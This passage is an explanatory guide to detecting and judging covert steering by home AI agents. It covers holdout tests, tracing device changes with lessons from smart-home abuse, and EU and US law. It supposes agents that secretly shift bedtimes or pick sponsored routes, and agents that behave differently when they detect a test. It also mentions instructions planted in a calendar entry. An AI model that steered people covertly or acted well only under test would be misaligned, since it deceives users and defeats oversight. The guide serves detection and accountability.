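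The outcome should also be measured by something the agent doesn't control. Motion sensors often miss people, so a sleep tracker or the time the resident plugs in a phone may be a better record of bedtime.

Carry-over is a problem because a run of dim evenings could shift the resident's body clock and make them sleepy on the next bright evening too. The two kinds of night would then look more alike, and the test would underestimate the effect. Investigators can switch the agent on or off for a week at a time and ignore the first two nights of each week, but an effect as slow as the one in the hospital lighting trial would need longer periods.

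Excluding nights when the resident overrides the agent can bias the result. Suppose friends visit on some of the nights when the agent dims the lamps, and the resident turns them back up. Dropping those nights would remove many of the late bedtimes from the dimming group and make dimming appear more effective than it is.

Here is an example of the analysis. After 36 nights of each kind, the average bedtime is 22:50 with the agent on and 23:18 with it off, a difference of 28 minutes. If bedtimes have a standard deviation of 45 minutes, the standard error of the difference is:

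45 × √(1/36 + 1/36) ≈ 10.6 minutes

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 49 minutes. As a check, the investigator can shuffle the "on" and "off" labels thousands of times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap of at least 28 minutes in either direction. Here, such a gap would appear in about 1% of shuffles. The agent very probably affects bedtime, but the test gives only a rough idea of how much.

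To find out whether the lamps or the heating made the difference, the investigator can use a separate random draw each night to decide whether to switch off each one, rather than switching everything off at once. This gives four kinds of night. Every night counts in both comparisons, so testing both takes hardly longer than testing one, as long as the effect of one doesn't depend strongly on the other.

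### How many nights a test needs

The rule of thumb given earlier, 16/d² nights of each kind, is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d². The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Without the rounding, and with the same standard deviation of 45 minutes, a 10-minute shift takes:

15.7 × (45/10)² ≈ 318 nights of each kind

The last column of the table shows how switching by the week and ignoring the first two nights of each week increases the amount of data needed. With an assumed correlation of 0.2 between nights in the same week, each group needs 1.8 times as many usable nights.

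| Shift in bedtime | Nights of each kind | One home, switching by the night | One home, switching by the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 318 | 21 months | Over 4 years |
| 15 minutes | 142 | 9 months | 2 years |
| 30 minutes | 36 | 10 weeks | 6 months |

Few households would keep to a random schedule for 21 months, and seasons, jobs and the agent's software would change in that time. Pooling data from many homes avoids both problems by shortening the test. The 10-minute test needs 636 nights in total, which 100 homes can provide in about a week, or in about a month if they switch conditions weekly.

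Each home needs its own random schedule, as in the trial by Bailey and colleagues. If the agent were off on the same nights in all 100 homes, a televised football match on one of those nights could delay bedtime across the homes and look like an effect of the agent.

An average across homes can also hide steering that affects only a few. If the agent brings bedtime forward by 30 minutes in one home out of ten and does nothing in the others, the average shift is 3 minutes. Detecting that would take about 11 times as many nights as detecting a 10-minute shift, or ten weeks with 100 homes. Bailey and colleagues repeated their events in every household, so they could also estimate an effect for each one. Such estimates can be used to find the few homes that react strongly.

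Inviting people to use a feature, as Ecobee did, is a much less efficient test than switching it on and off directly. When an invitation changes whether the feature is on in only 24% of homes, the average effect is only 24% as large, and detecting it requires about 17 times as many homes.

### Agents and operators that behave differently when tested

A holdout test assumes that the agent behaves during "on" nights as it would if nobody were testing it. An operator that knew about the test could tell the agent to stop influencing the user until the test ended. A capable agent might also infer from its instructions or the pattern of nights that someone was testing it. If the agent stopped for either reason, the two kinds of night would look the same and the result would be falsely reassuring. This risk is so far hypothetical for home agents, but Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel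 cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Blinding, which means hiding who or what is in which group, is a partial remedy. Bailey and colleagues told households about an event only 21 hours before it began. They also kept secret how they calculated each household's normal electricity use, because people who knew could have used more beforehand to earn a larger reward. An investigator can likewise hide the schedule of "on" and "off" nights from the operator and have a separate controller do the switching. On "off" nights, this controller blocks the agent's commands and applies the fixed settings, while the agent continues to issue commands as usual.

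This doesn't hide the test completely, since an agent with a thermometer can tell that the room has not cooled. So the investigator should compare the agent's commands during the test with those in earlier logs. If the agent lowered the heating on 26 of the 30 nights before the test but on only 10 of the 36 "on" nights, something changed when the test began.

A permanent holdout, in which the agent is off on a random tenth of nights, makes it harder for the agent to behave well only during a test, because there is no special test period for it to notice. Detecting a 30-minute shift this way takes about 196 nights instead of 71, but the household goes without the agent on only about 20 of them.

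The resident should agree to the test but not know the schedule, because someone who expects dim lamps to make them sleepy may go to bed early. They may still see the lamps dim, so the investigator can ask them each morning whether they think the agent was on. Over 72 nights, a resident who was guessing would be right about 36 times, and 45 or more correct answers would suggest that they could tell. If the agent shifts the resident's bedtime but their answers are no better than chance, the investigator has evidence that the agent influenced them without their noticing.

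### Who can run these tests

Operators can run holdout tests most easily because they already control the software in thousands of homes, and they may not have to tell their customers. Blonz and colleagues report that they did not have ethics board approval, partly because their employer at the time had no such board, and that the data were anonymous and shared voluntarily. The risk is that an operator could use holdout tests to learn which way of dimming the lamps sends people to bed earliest. An operator that found such an effect would have little reason to publish it.

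A regulator with the necessary powers could require operators to run a test with a registered plan and hand over the results, or could have an independent group control the random schedule. This would take little extra work for operators that already test new features on random groups of customers.

To test for influence, a household needs a way to block the agent's commands without disabling the heating or lights. A single household can realistically detect only large effects, such as a 30-minute shift in bedtime, but a consumer organisation with 100 volunteers could look for a 10-minute shift within a month.

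## Tracing a change to its source, with lessons from smart-home abuse

A holdout test can show that a resident goes to bed earlier when the agent controls the lamps, but not why a lamp dimmed on a night when the agent was off. The lamp may be faulty or following a schedule somebody set years ago. The operator or an electricity company may have dimmed it as part of a programme. An intruder may have broken into the account, or someone who knows the password may be using the app from another town.

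People whose partners abused them through smart-home devices have had to sort out these possibilities, often without help. Their cases are the best-documented examples of people being influenced through their own homes, though the abuser was a person, not an AI agent. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and online accounts, so it can show how such influence works and how people trace it, but not how common it is.

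### Homes that seemed to change by themselves

*Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, a 2018 New York Times article by Bowles, drew on more than 30 interviews with domestic abuse survivors, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it. The code on another woman's front-door lock changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Helpline callers said they felt as if they were going crazy.

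The head of a Californian shelter described thermostats that suddenly jumped to 100°F and speakers that blasted music. She said some people realised only after a few days in the shelter that someone had been abusing them. Time away may have worked a little like the "off" nights of a holdout test, because it let them compare life with and without the devices.

In *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues ran 25,000 Google searches for such cases, examined 320 of the resulting pages and found 162 relevant. These pages described 32 types of device that people had used, or could use, to spy on or harass someone. Eleven could disrupt the home itself, for example by changing the temperature or flickering the lights. The researchers did not check the accounts, and they included uses that were merely plausible.

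They sorted the methods into four patterns: hiding a device, using a device without permission, exploiting a secondary feature, and using a device as its maker intended. An abuser who lowers the heating from their own account fits the last pattern, and a security check would find nothing wrong because nobody has broken in. In *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, Hutchings argues that software cannot distinguish care from control in such cases, because a parent checking that a child has reached school and an abuser tracking a partner use the same features in the same way.

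### How survivors found the source

For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed 3 abuse survivors and 17 advocates for survivors in the United States. The participants described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. The researchers found 21 barriers to identifying or stopping this abuse.

Most of the abuse was surveillance. Fourteen participants described hidden trackers and 13 described hidden cameras. Probably six described harassment through thermostats, lights, televisions and similar devices; the paper reports seven, but one advocate appears twice in its list. In one case, flickering lights kept the survivor awake and temperature changes raised the energy bill. This is direct evidence that someone who controls a home can disrupt a person's sleep, but not that they can affect it subtly, such as by gently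 dimming the lamps.

Survivors usually began by elimination. An abuser would mention a private conversation, and the survivor would remember the camera in the room. One survivor checked the settings of a Ring doorbell and found her partner's phone among the authorised devices. About half of the participants mentioned accidental discoveries. A low-battery light revealed one hidden camera, and a Wi-Fi technician noticed other hidden cameras connected to a router.

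In *Smart Homes, Smart Harms*, Knittel (2023) studied survivors' accounts from interviews in Michigan and posts on Reddit. Knittel calls their investigations "misuse forensics" and divides them into three stages: suspecting, weighing evidence and explanations, and taking action. Many survivors repeated the stages when the abuser introduced a new device weeks or months later.

One interviewee, Alyssa, became suspicious when her partner, who lived elsewhere, kept asking about her movements and seemed to know the answers already. Alyssa first considered whether friends had been telling her partner. She then discovered that her partner had been listening through the Alexa system in her home and had installed a camera. Knittel notes that interviewees found it hard to separate what they had thought at the time from what they learned later, so their reasoning may have been less orderly than their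 accounts suggest.

### Doubting themselves and being doubted

Some abusers encouraged people to distrust their own memory. In one account from the web study by Stephenson and colleagues, an abuser could change the front door code, persuade the survivor that she had forgotten it, and change it again the next day. In another, a woman felt for weeks that someone was watching her. Her boyfriend called her paranoid, and then she found the webcam he had hidden.

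The devices rarely provided conclusive evidence. An advocate told Stephenson and colleagues about a woman whose partner was harassing her with a thermostat. Nobody else had control of it, but she had no proof that he was responsible. Survivors without proof may also struggle to get help. One survivor said that when she tried to file paperwork, nobody cared unless she was bleeding or bruised. A police officer told another that she probably knew more about the technology than he did.

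A search that finds nothing often fails to reassure people, because the mechanic or technician may have missed something. An investigator of covert influence should expect the same problem. Residents' reports of an event are worth writing down with dates and times even if no log supports them, since many devices would not have logged it.

### The account holder controls the evidence

Usually one person in a household installs the devices and keeps the passwords. Many devices require a single administrator account, so this person may decide who else can change the settings or see the history. In all of Knittel's cases, the abusers had bought and set up the devices, and survivors could rarely see what the devices had recorded.

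One survivor's Amazon account was connected to all the smart devices in her home, but the Ring doorbell was on her partner's Ring account. Amazon told her she could not unlink the doorbell without his password. The doorbell recorded when someone watched the live video, but not which user, and anyone who shared the device could delete the entry.

At the time of the web study, the ten-day history of Google's Nest thermostat showed which user had made each change. Philips Hue lamps had no easily accessible log, and some owners wrote their own software to keep one. Someone trying to trace a change may therefore depend on records that the person who made it can read, delete or withhold.

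Courts have occasionally solved this problem. In one restraining order hearing, a judge asked an abuser for the code to the thermostat he had taken over, and the woman living in the house could then reset it. Another survivor had to wait until her divorce settled who owned the smart bulbs.

### Safety when abuse is possible

Anyone who suspects that a partner, former partner or relative is responsible for the changes should speak to a domestic abuse service before trying to trace the changes. They should use a phone or computer that the suspected person cannot access. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.

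Ordinary security advice can be dangerous in this situation. An abuser may get an alert when somebody changes a password, or notice that a camera is off. About half of the participants in the interview study raised this risk, and a lawyer told Bowles that an abuser who sees a disabled device may become more violent. In one case, police removed a tracker from a woman's car, but a new one appeared days later, and there were more than ten over several months.

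For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 2,797 questions from a Reddit forum about stalking. The answers came from web pages, Reddit threads and five chatbots. In the sample they checked by hand, 17.3% of web pages, 13.3% of threads and 19.6% of chatbot answers contained damaging guidance. Every chatbot, including the two designed for survivors, gave some advice that ignored the risk of escalation, so a chatbot is no substitute for an advocate. The forum covers many kinds of stalking, and the rates for smart-home questions may differ.

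Leaving a device working can be safer than disabling it. One advocate recommended that a client keep an AirTag she had found, but store it apart from the things she carried. This limited what the abuser could learn, didn't reveal that she had found it, and preserved the evidence. Switching everything off may also isolate the person from friends and help.

### A procedure for tracing a change

If there is no sign of abuse, an investigator can trace a change in five steps:

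1. Preserve the records before altering anything.
2. List every account, device and automation that could have made the change.
3. Match each change to whoever or whatever initiated it.
4. Check for programmes run by an energy company, landlord or operator.
5. Pause one controller at a time and see whether the changes stop.

The order matters because later steps can destroy evidence that earlier ones need. Resetting a thermostat, for example, may erase its history. The investigator should export the logs or photograph the screens, note the time of each change, and store copies somewhere that the home's administrator cannot edit. Some histories cover only ten days, so the investigator should do this as soon as anyone becomes suspicious.

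The list in step 2 should include old phones, shared family accounts, voice assistants, linked services, schedules and physical remote controls. A person may have access to a device in more than one way. To remove someone from an Alexa device, a resident may have to deal with both the Alexa account and the Amazon Household. Access to cars needs checking too, because a connected app can lock the doors, change the temperature or stop the engine from anywhere. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warns that paired keys and secondary user profiles can let someone keep control of a car after others think that person has gone.

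Pages that list recent logins can help, but they are weak evidence. *Account Security Interfaces* (Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) called them unintuitive and untrustworthy. *Encrypted Access Logging for Online Accounts* (Ortega Pérez, Daffalla and Ristenpart) explains that they rely on easily faked details supplied by the device logging in. An unfamiliar phone on the list deserves investigation, but an intruder could still have access even if every phone listed is familiar.

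Ordinary access is still a better first guess than hacking. In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings (2025) gave smart devices to 25 people at two events and asked them to find abusive uses. Participants had varied technical skills, but they all focused on non-technical methods. They began by exploring the app or other controls 23 times and the physical device 19 times, but started with a specific idea for an attack only 3 times. Most of the technical attacks they suggested were not feasible.

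### Matching changes to their initiators

Suppose the living-room setpoint fell 12 times in 30 days without any resident remembering a change. The records might look like this:

| Changes | What the records show | Likely initiator | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, at about 21:40 | Commands from the agent's account | The agent, or someone instructing it | Requests, calendar entries and routines from before each change |
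| 3, at 18:00 | Commands from the energy company's service, on days it announced in emails | A programme to reduce peak demand | Who enrolled the home, and on what terms |
| 1, at 02:15 | A command from a former flatmate's phone | The flatmate, or whoever has the phone | Whether the phone still has access |
| 1, at 07:30 | No command, but the thermostat restarted a minute earlier | A fault | Whether the same thing happens after another restart |

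The account that issued a command does not always belong to whoever caused it. A resident in another room could ask the agent to lower the heating, or write a routine that does so whenever a certain person is home alone. An outsider could plant an instruction for the agent in a calendar entry. The investigator has to trace the command back to a person's decision, the agent's own initiative or a fault.

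Automations can mislead in a similar way. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) includes attacks in which someone fakes a physical event, such as movement in a room, to annoy the residents. If the faked movement turned on the lights, the automation would be working properly but responding to a false trigger. Comparing the sensor's readings with those of a second sensor in the same room can reveal the fake.

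Energy programmes are easier to identify because they usually affect many homes at once, often on very hot or cold days. A neighbour with the same supplier may have seen the same change at the same minute. People forget that they enrolled, or a landlord or previous occupant may have enrolled the home, so the investigator should ask the company even if everyone at home denies signing up.

### Isolating one controller at a time

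Records can attribute an action to the wrong account, so it is worth testing the explanation. Pausing a controller is better than deleting it because the investigator can restore it later and see whether the changes return. In the example, the agent's account lowered the setpoint on 7 of 30 evenings. If pausing the agent made no difference, the chance of seeing no such changes for 12 evenings would be:

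(23/30)¹² ≈ 0.04, or 4%

Twelve evenings without a change while the agent is paused would therefore be fairly good evidence that the agent was involved, provided the changes normally occur independently and at a steady rate. The evidence is stronger if the changes return after the investigator restarts the agent. If they continue while the agent is paused, someone or something else may be using its account.

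This method is too slow for rare events. If a change occurs once in 30 nights, reaching the same standard would take about 94 quiet nights, so the records are a much better guide to the 02:15 command.

Pausing several controllers together may stop the problem without revealing its source. Changing the Wi-Fi password, for example, disconnects the agent, the energy company and the former flatmate at once. A friend who changed the password for one survivor in the interview study then spent a couple of hours reconnecting everything.

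If a lamp still changes after the investigator has disconnected it from every network, the cause is probably a fault, a timer inside the lamp or someone using the switch. If the changes stop when the agent is off, the investigator knows that they depended on the agent. To learn why the agent made them, the investigator still has to examine its inputs, the options it passed over and any payments.

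### Where the comparison with a steering agent fails

An abuser often wants the victim to notice the effect, since flickering lights or a thermostat at 100°F frighten only people who notice them. An agent that steers a resident towards an earlier bedtime or a sponsor's washing powder benefits from going unnoticed, because the resident might otherwise override it. The changed lock code falls in between, because the abuser wanted the woman to notice the effect but not its cause.

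Knittel's dissertation limits this contrast, because in virtually every case the abuser used the devices without the survivor's knowledge, usually for surveillance. But abusers revealed what they knew, as when Alyssa's partner asked about her movements, and this gave survivors a clue that users of a steering agent would lack. An operator that knew when a resident went to bed would have no reason to mention it. The nearest equivalent clue would be a pattern in who benefits, such as purchases that keep favouring one seller.

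Steering by an agent may be easier to investigate than smart-home abuse in one respect, because an operator's software may behave the same way in thousands of homes. Investigators can pool records from those homes or run a holdout test across them. An abuser usually targets one household, which leaves nothing to compare it with, and few survivors could safely take part in a test that switched the abuser's access on and off at random.

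The documented cases also come only from people who eventually became suspicious. Stephenson and colleagues had difficulty finding participants, partly because survivors often cannot prove the abuse. The interviews therefore leave out people who never noticed anything, who would most resemble the users of an agent that hides its steering well.

### When monitoring becomes a means of control

Records that help trace a change can also help someone control another person. Five participants in the interview study described abusers who used activity logs and notifications from alarms, garage doors or lights to follow a survivor's movements. The slides for Turk and Hutchings's study also list logs and calendars as tools for gaslighting, or making someone doubt their own memory or judgement. For example, an abuser could add a false calendar entry to persuade someone that they had forgotten an appointment.

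The risk is serious in investigations of home agents, because a holdout test needs a record of when the resident goes to bed, and the person who requests the investigation may be the one who controls the household. An investigator should speak to each adult alone, ask what they are willing to have recorded, and avoid sending the full log to someone just because they own the account.

Several designs could reduce the danger:

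- Logs could name the user who took each action and prevent any one resident from deleting entries. Stephenson and colleagues recommend this but warn that more detailed logs could give abusers another way to watch people.
- Shared devices could show everyone at home who has access, when sensors are active and which other services are connected. eSafety reports that many products lack these features. Citing Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2025), in *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, it adds that online control panels often fail to alert users to attempted logins.
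- Access could depend on who lives in the home, so that every resident can control shared devices and people lose access when they move out. The system would need some way of knowing who lives there, though, and tracking people's presence to find out would create another surveillance risk.
- The log could record device actions separately from people's movements. Each resident could then keep their own bedtime record and share it only for an agreed test.

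Privacy technology can help with some of this. *Proteus* (Goutam, Kippen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to analyse device logs without exposing the personal information in them. The method is designed for phones, and it would protect a household better from an outside analyst than from another resident. In a home with two people, replacing their names with codes would hide very little. *Trace* (Gerhart, Ortega Pérez and Ristenpart, 2026) addresses the unreliable login lists with a system that gives users a complete record of the devices that accessed an account, without letting the service track those devices.

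Manufacturers can also look for ways a product could be misused before they sell it. *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025) proposes a checklist called HARMS, which covers harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. The designer of a home agent could ask whether one resident can tell the agent to ignore another's overrides, or to keep the lights off in a particular room.

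Agents may also make existing logs more useful to an abuser, who could ask what time somebody came home instead of reading through thousands of entries. Operators could let the agent answer questions about what it did to the lights and heating but have it refuse questions about when other adults left, returned or went to bed.

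## Deciding whether the influence is wrongful and what can be done

An investigator may be able to show that a resident goes to bed earlier when the agent controls the lamps, and that the agent dimmed them on its own initiative. To decide whether this wronged the resident, the investigator also needs to know whether anyone told the resident about the influence, whether the resident would endorse it, and who gains from it. The following three findings are invented, but an investigator's tests and audits could produce each of them.

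### An energy-saving mode the user forgot

Last winter, the user switched on an energy-saving mode whose description mentioned cooler evenings. The agent now lowers the living room temperature from 21 to 19 degrees at 21:40, and the energy supplier pays the operator for each cut. A holdout test shows that the user goes to bed 20 minutes earlier on those nights. The user no longer remembers the mode.

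In the operator's favour, the user knew the aim, agreed to it and can switch the mode off. People also forget direct debits to charities, and forgetting does not cancel their consent. The user's energy bills are probably lower too.

However, the description did not mention earlier nights or the supplier's payment, and other residents may never have agreed to anything. Leaving the mode on is also weak evidence of approval, as the Canadian trial by Bailey and colleagues suggests.

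The mode is probably acceptable as long as the cuts stay within its description. It would become wrongful if the operator learned that people were going to bed earlier and didn't tell them, or gradually made the cuts deeper. A yearly reminder that mentions the payment and any known effect on bedtime would remove most of the doubt. If an operator avoids sending this reminder because it expects people to leave, it already suspects that they would not endorse the mode.

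### Earlier nights for the user's health

In the second case, the agent infers from the log that the user sleeps too little and starts dimming the lamps at half past nine. The user goes to bed 30 minutes earlier and sleeps longer. The user has never mentioned their sleep, nobody has explained the dimming, and the operator earns nothing from it.

The user benefits, and many people would endorse the change if they knew about it. But secret help is still manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account. The agent also had to guess what the user would want. Thirty minutes a night adds up to about 180 hours a year, and for someone who works late, those hours may be most of their time with a partner. More sleep might be worth losing that time, but the user should decide.

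Telling users that an agent is dimming the lights to help them sleep is unlikely to ruin the effect, because evening light affects the body clock whether or not people know why a lamp is dim. This makes secrecy harder to defend. The agent could offer once to dim the lights, and would lose little except its influence on users who would have refused. Dimming the lights secretly is therefore wrong, though not seriously so if the user can easily reverse it and comes to no harm.

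### Routes chosen for a sponsor

Suppose a car passes a café on 96 of 200 trips, the operator's records show that the café pays each time, and nobody has told the rider.

If the agent chooses the route past the café only when it is as fast as the others, the rider loses no time, and the payments may keep fares down. Also, no one has shown that driving past this café makes the rider buy more coffee.

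But the rider relies on the agent to choose on their behalf. According to the law firm Bristows, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has warned in its research that agents may not act as a "faithful servant" to users and could pursue commercial goals instead. Small delays may also add up. The patent application for a bidding system allows four-minute detours, which would add more than 13 hours to the rider's travel time over 200 trips.

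The sponsored routes are the most clearly wrongful of these examples, because the operator sold a choice that the rider thought the agent was making on their behalf. The same routes could be a fair trade if the app disclosed the sponsor's payment and let the rider pay a stated price for the fastest route.

### If every default influences someone

An operator could reply that influence is unavoidable, because a room has to be at some temperature and a car has to take some street. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this argument about choices in general in *Nudge* (2008), and it is correct. An agent that kept the lamps bright could also influence its user, by delaying bedtime.

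The argument explains why the operator had to choose a temperature, but not why it chose 19 degrees in return for a payment or hid the reason. Thaler and Sunstein themselves accept a publicity principle, which rules out policies that their designers could not or would not defend in public. The sponsored routes would probably fail that test, but the energy-saving mode could pass it.

Making defaults easy to reverse also matters, because it limits the harm from a bad one. But this only helps people who know about the default and believe they can change it. Some of the Delaware dorm residents did not believe they could, so an override button is not enough without disclosure.

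### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. A breach requires a prohibited technique, a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that these guidelines are non-binding.

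The technique must be subliminal (beyond a person's consciousness) or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and that the final ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The ban could therefore cover an agent that learned to steer people because its developers rewarded it for avoiding overrides. According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques in training.

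It is unclear whether slow dimming counts as subliminal. The Act's recitals refer to sounds, images and video that people cannot perceive, whereas a resident can see that a lamp is dim even if they missed the change. The closest example in the guidelines to a change in a home's surroundings is sensory manipulation, in which background audio or images alter people's mood and lead to significant harm. Light and temperature could work similarly, but a regulator or court would have to accept the comparison.

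The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A holdout test can show that the resident would otherwise have gone to bed later, but not that the agent impaired their ability to decide. The operator could argue that the resident felt sleepy and sensibly went to bed. Lawful persuasion is excluded under the guidelines, which associate it with transparency. A hidden purpose would therefore weaken the operator's case.

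Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, this includes physical, psychological and financial harm, and its significance depends partly on how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the person is. None of the three findings clearly meets this standard. A stronger case would be an agent that kept an older person's flat at 16 degrees to earn payments from an energy supplier, since cold homes can damage health.

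Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the EU has finalised its Digital Omnibus, which includes changes to its AI rules. An investigator should therefore check the latest consolidated text before making a complaint.

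### EU consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU consumer law in this area, prohibits traders from hiding a commercial purpose if this is likely to change a consumer's decision about a purchase or service, even if it causes no significant harm. The directive also applies outside websites and apps, so it could cover a sponsor's hidden influence on purchases and perhaps on routes.

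However, an agent that secretly makes its user go to bed earlier could fall outside consumer law, because a bedtime is not normally an economic decision, and outside the AI Act, because the harm is too small.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposed regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), keeps the directive's general rules and adds new ones on dark patterns, addictive design and other digital practices. It is still a proposal in December 2026, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches.

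Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU law has generally defined online interfaces as software, including websites and apps. The agent's app would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a lamp the agent controls would. The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would always be unfair. Dolejš gives three examples in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*: creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making a highlighted option look like the only one. All three normally depend on something the consumer sees or hears, so they would not cover a silent change to the heating.

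Articles 26 and 27 deal directly with agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Dolejš, a user would have to choose one of three levels of autonomy at first use:

- The user confirms every contract.
- The user confirms only certain kinds, for example those above a maximum price.
- The agent makes contracts without confirmation.

The user could change this choice at any time. An agent would have to state the price and the seller's identity before asking for approval. A further duty to inform consumers is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

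These articles would apply to washing powder and hotel bookings, but not to lighting. They might not cover sponsored routes either, because the agent chooses the streets after the rider has agreed to the ride.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use AI agents. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. The three levels of autonomy seem open to that criticism, because someone who chooses full autonomy on the first day could forget about it, like the user with the energy-saving mode.

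### US law and the Epic Games case

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

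The FTC applied these rules to dark patterns in its case against Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*. It alleged that a confusing button layout led players to buy items by accident with a single press, for example while waking the game from sleep mode. It also alleged that Epic ignored more than a million complaints and used internal testing to make the cancellation and refund options harder to find. Epic settled in 2022, agreeing to pay $245 million for refunds, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

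The accidental purchases resemble orders that an agent places silently, because nobody had to persuade the player to buy anything. But players could see the charges on their bills and complain. A rider driven past a sponsor's café has no bill to dispute, so the FTC might never hear about the route.

If the app promised "the best route for you", the hidden payments could make that promise deceptive. Showing that the practice was unfair would require evidence from many riders. The FTC can treat a small harm to many people as substantial, so four-minute detours for a million riders might qualify even though one rider's detours would not.

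### Rules for robotaxis

*Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, describes the rules in Arizona and California. In Arizona, companies must tell riders the fare before the trip, send a receipt afterwards and keep a digital record. California's utilities regulator requires data on each trip, including its start, end and distance. The regulator could use these data to find unusually long routes, but would need the operator's contracts to tell whether someone had paid the operator to take them.

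Neither state appears to have a specific rule against selling influence over a route, but older taxi law offers a possible model. Nevada prohibits drivers regulated by the state's taxi authority from taking a longer route than necessary unless the passenger asks for it. A similar rule for robotaxis would prevent detours for sponsors, but not a biased choice between equally short routes.

### What evidence a household could obtain

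Proving a breach usually requires evidence that only the operator has. In the EU, the Data Act gives users access to much of a device's log but not to the operator's contracts with sponsors.

| Law | Evidence that would support a breach | What a household could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A prohibited technique, its effect on a decision, and significant harm | Logs, holdout results and medical or financial records, but probably not the agent's training objectives |
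| EU consumer law now in force | A hidden commercial purpose and its likely effect on an economic decision | Receipts and perhaps the options the agent passed over, but rarely the sponsor's contract |
| Digital Fairness Act, if adopted | A manipulative interface, or no choice about the agent's autonomy | Screenshots and the operator's written confirmation of the user's choice |
| US law on deception and unfairness | A misleading claim or omission, or substantial injury | Advertisements, receipts and their own losses, but not internal tests or other customers' losses |
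| Arizona and California robotaxi rules | Missing fare information, receipts or trip records | Their own receipts and a phone's record of the route |

Regulators and courts can demand documents that the household cannot. A complaint should therefore give the regulator a good reason to ask for those documents, but it doesn't need to prove the whole case.

### Responses, from cheapest to most expensive

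Telling the user takes almost no effort. The explanation should cover what the agent did, how it affected them, how certain these findings are, and who gained. If another resident may be responsible for abuse, the investigator should get advice from a domestic abuse service before telling anyone in the home. Telling the user lets them decide what to do, but it does not stop the influence unless they act.

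A user can narrow the agent's discretion in a few minutes, for example by fixing the heating at 21 degrees until 23:00, naming a brand of washing powder and requiring the fastest route. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the CMA wants agents to have well-defined boundaries and effective ways to override them. But an agent can still favour someone within those boundaries. Requiring the fastest route doesn't help when two routes take equally long and only one passes a sponsor. Tighter limits also make the agent less useful.

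Requiring approval takes up the user's time every week. Users could not approve 400 actions a day, but they could manage to approve new brands, purchases above a certain price and lasting changes to the evening routine. The approval request should show comparable options and any payment. In its guidance, the CMA already tells businesses to disclose material limits on recommendations, which could include commercial relationships that influence them, according to the law firm TLT. Even so, users may start approving everything out of habit, and the agent still chooses which options to show them.

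Replacing the agent may mean buying new equipment and losing the preferences the old one learned. Closing the account may delete the logs, so the user should export them first. The CMA supports data mobility so that users do not get locked in, and *Regulating Robotaxis* proposes letting riders cancel subscriptions at any time with a partial refund. However, a new agent could have the same sponsors or be built on the same model.

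Complaining to a regulator may be free, but it can take more of the household's time than the other options. A useful complaint includes dated logs, the holdout results, the options the agent passed over and any promises the operator made. In the EU, a complaint about hidden sponsorship goes mainly to the national consumer authority, and one about a suspected breach of Article 5 goes to the market surveillance authority. Americans can complain to the FTC or their state's attorney general, and the CMA handles such cases in the UK.

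A regulator can obtain contracts and internal tests, and can change how the agent behaves in every home. But it may take years or decide not to investigate, and a fine does not automatically compensate the user. The regulator may also have no power to act when an agent secretly influences someone to go to bed half an hour early, if this causes no significant harm and doesn't affect a purchase.
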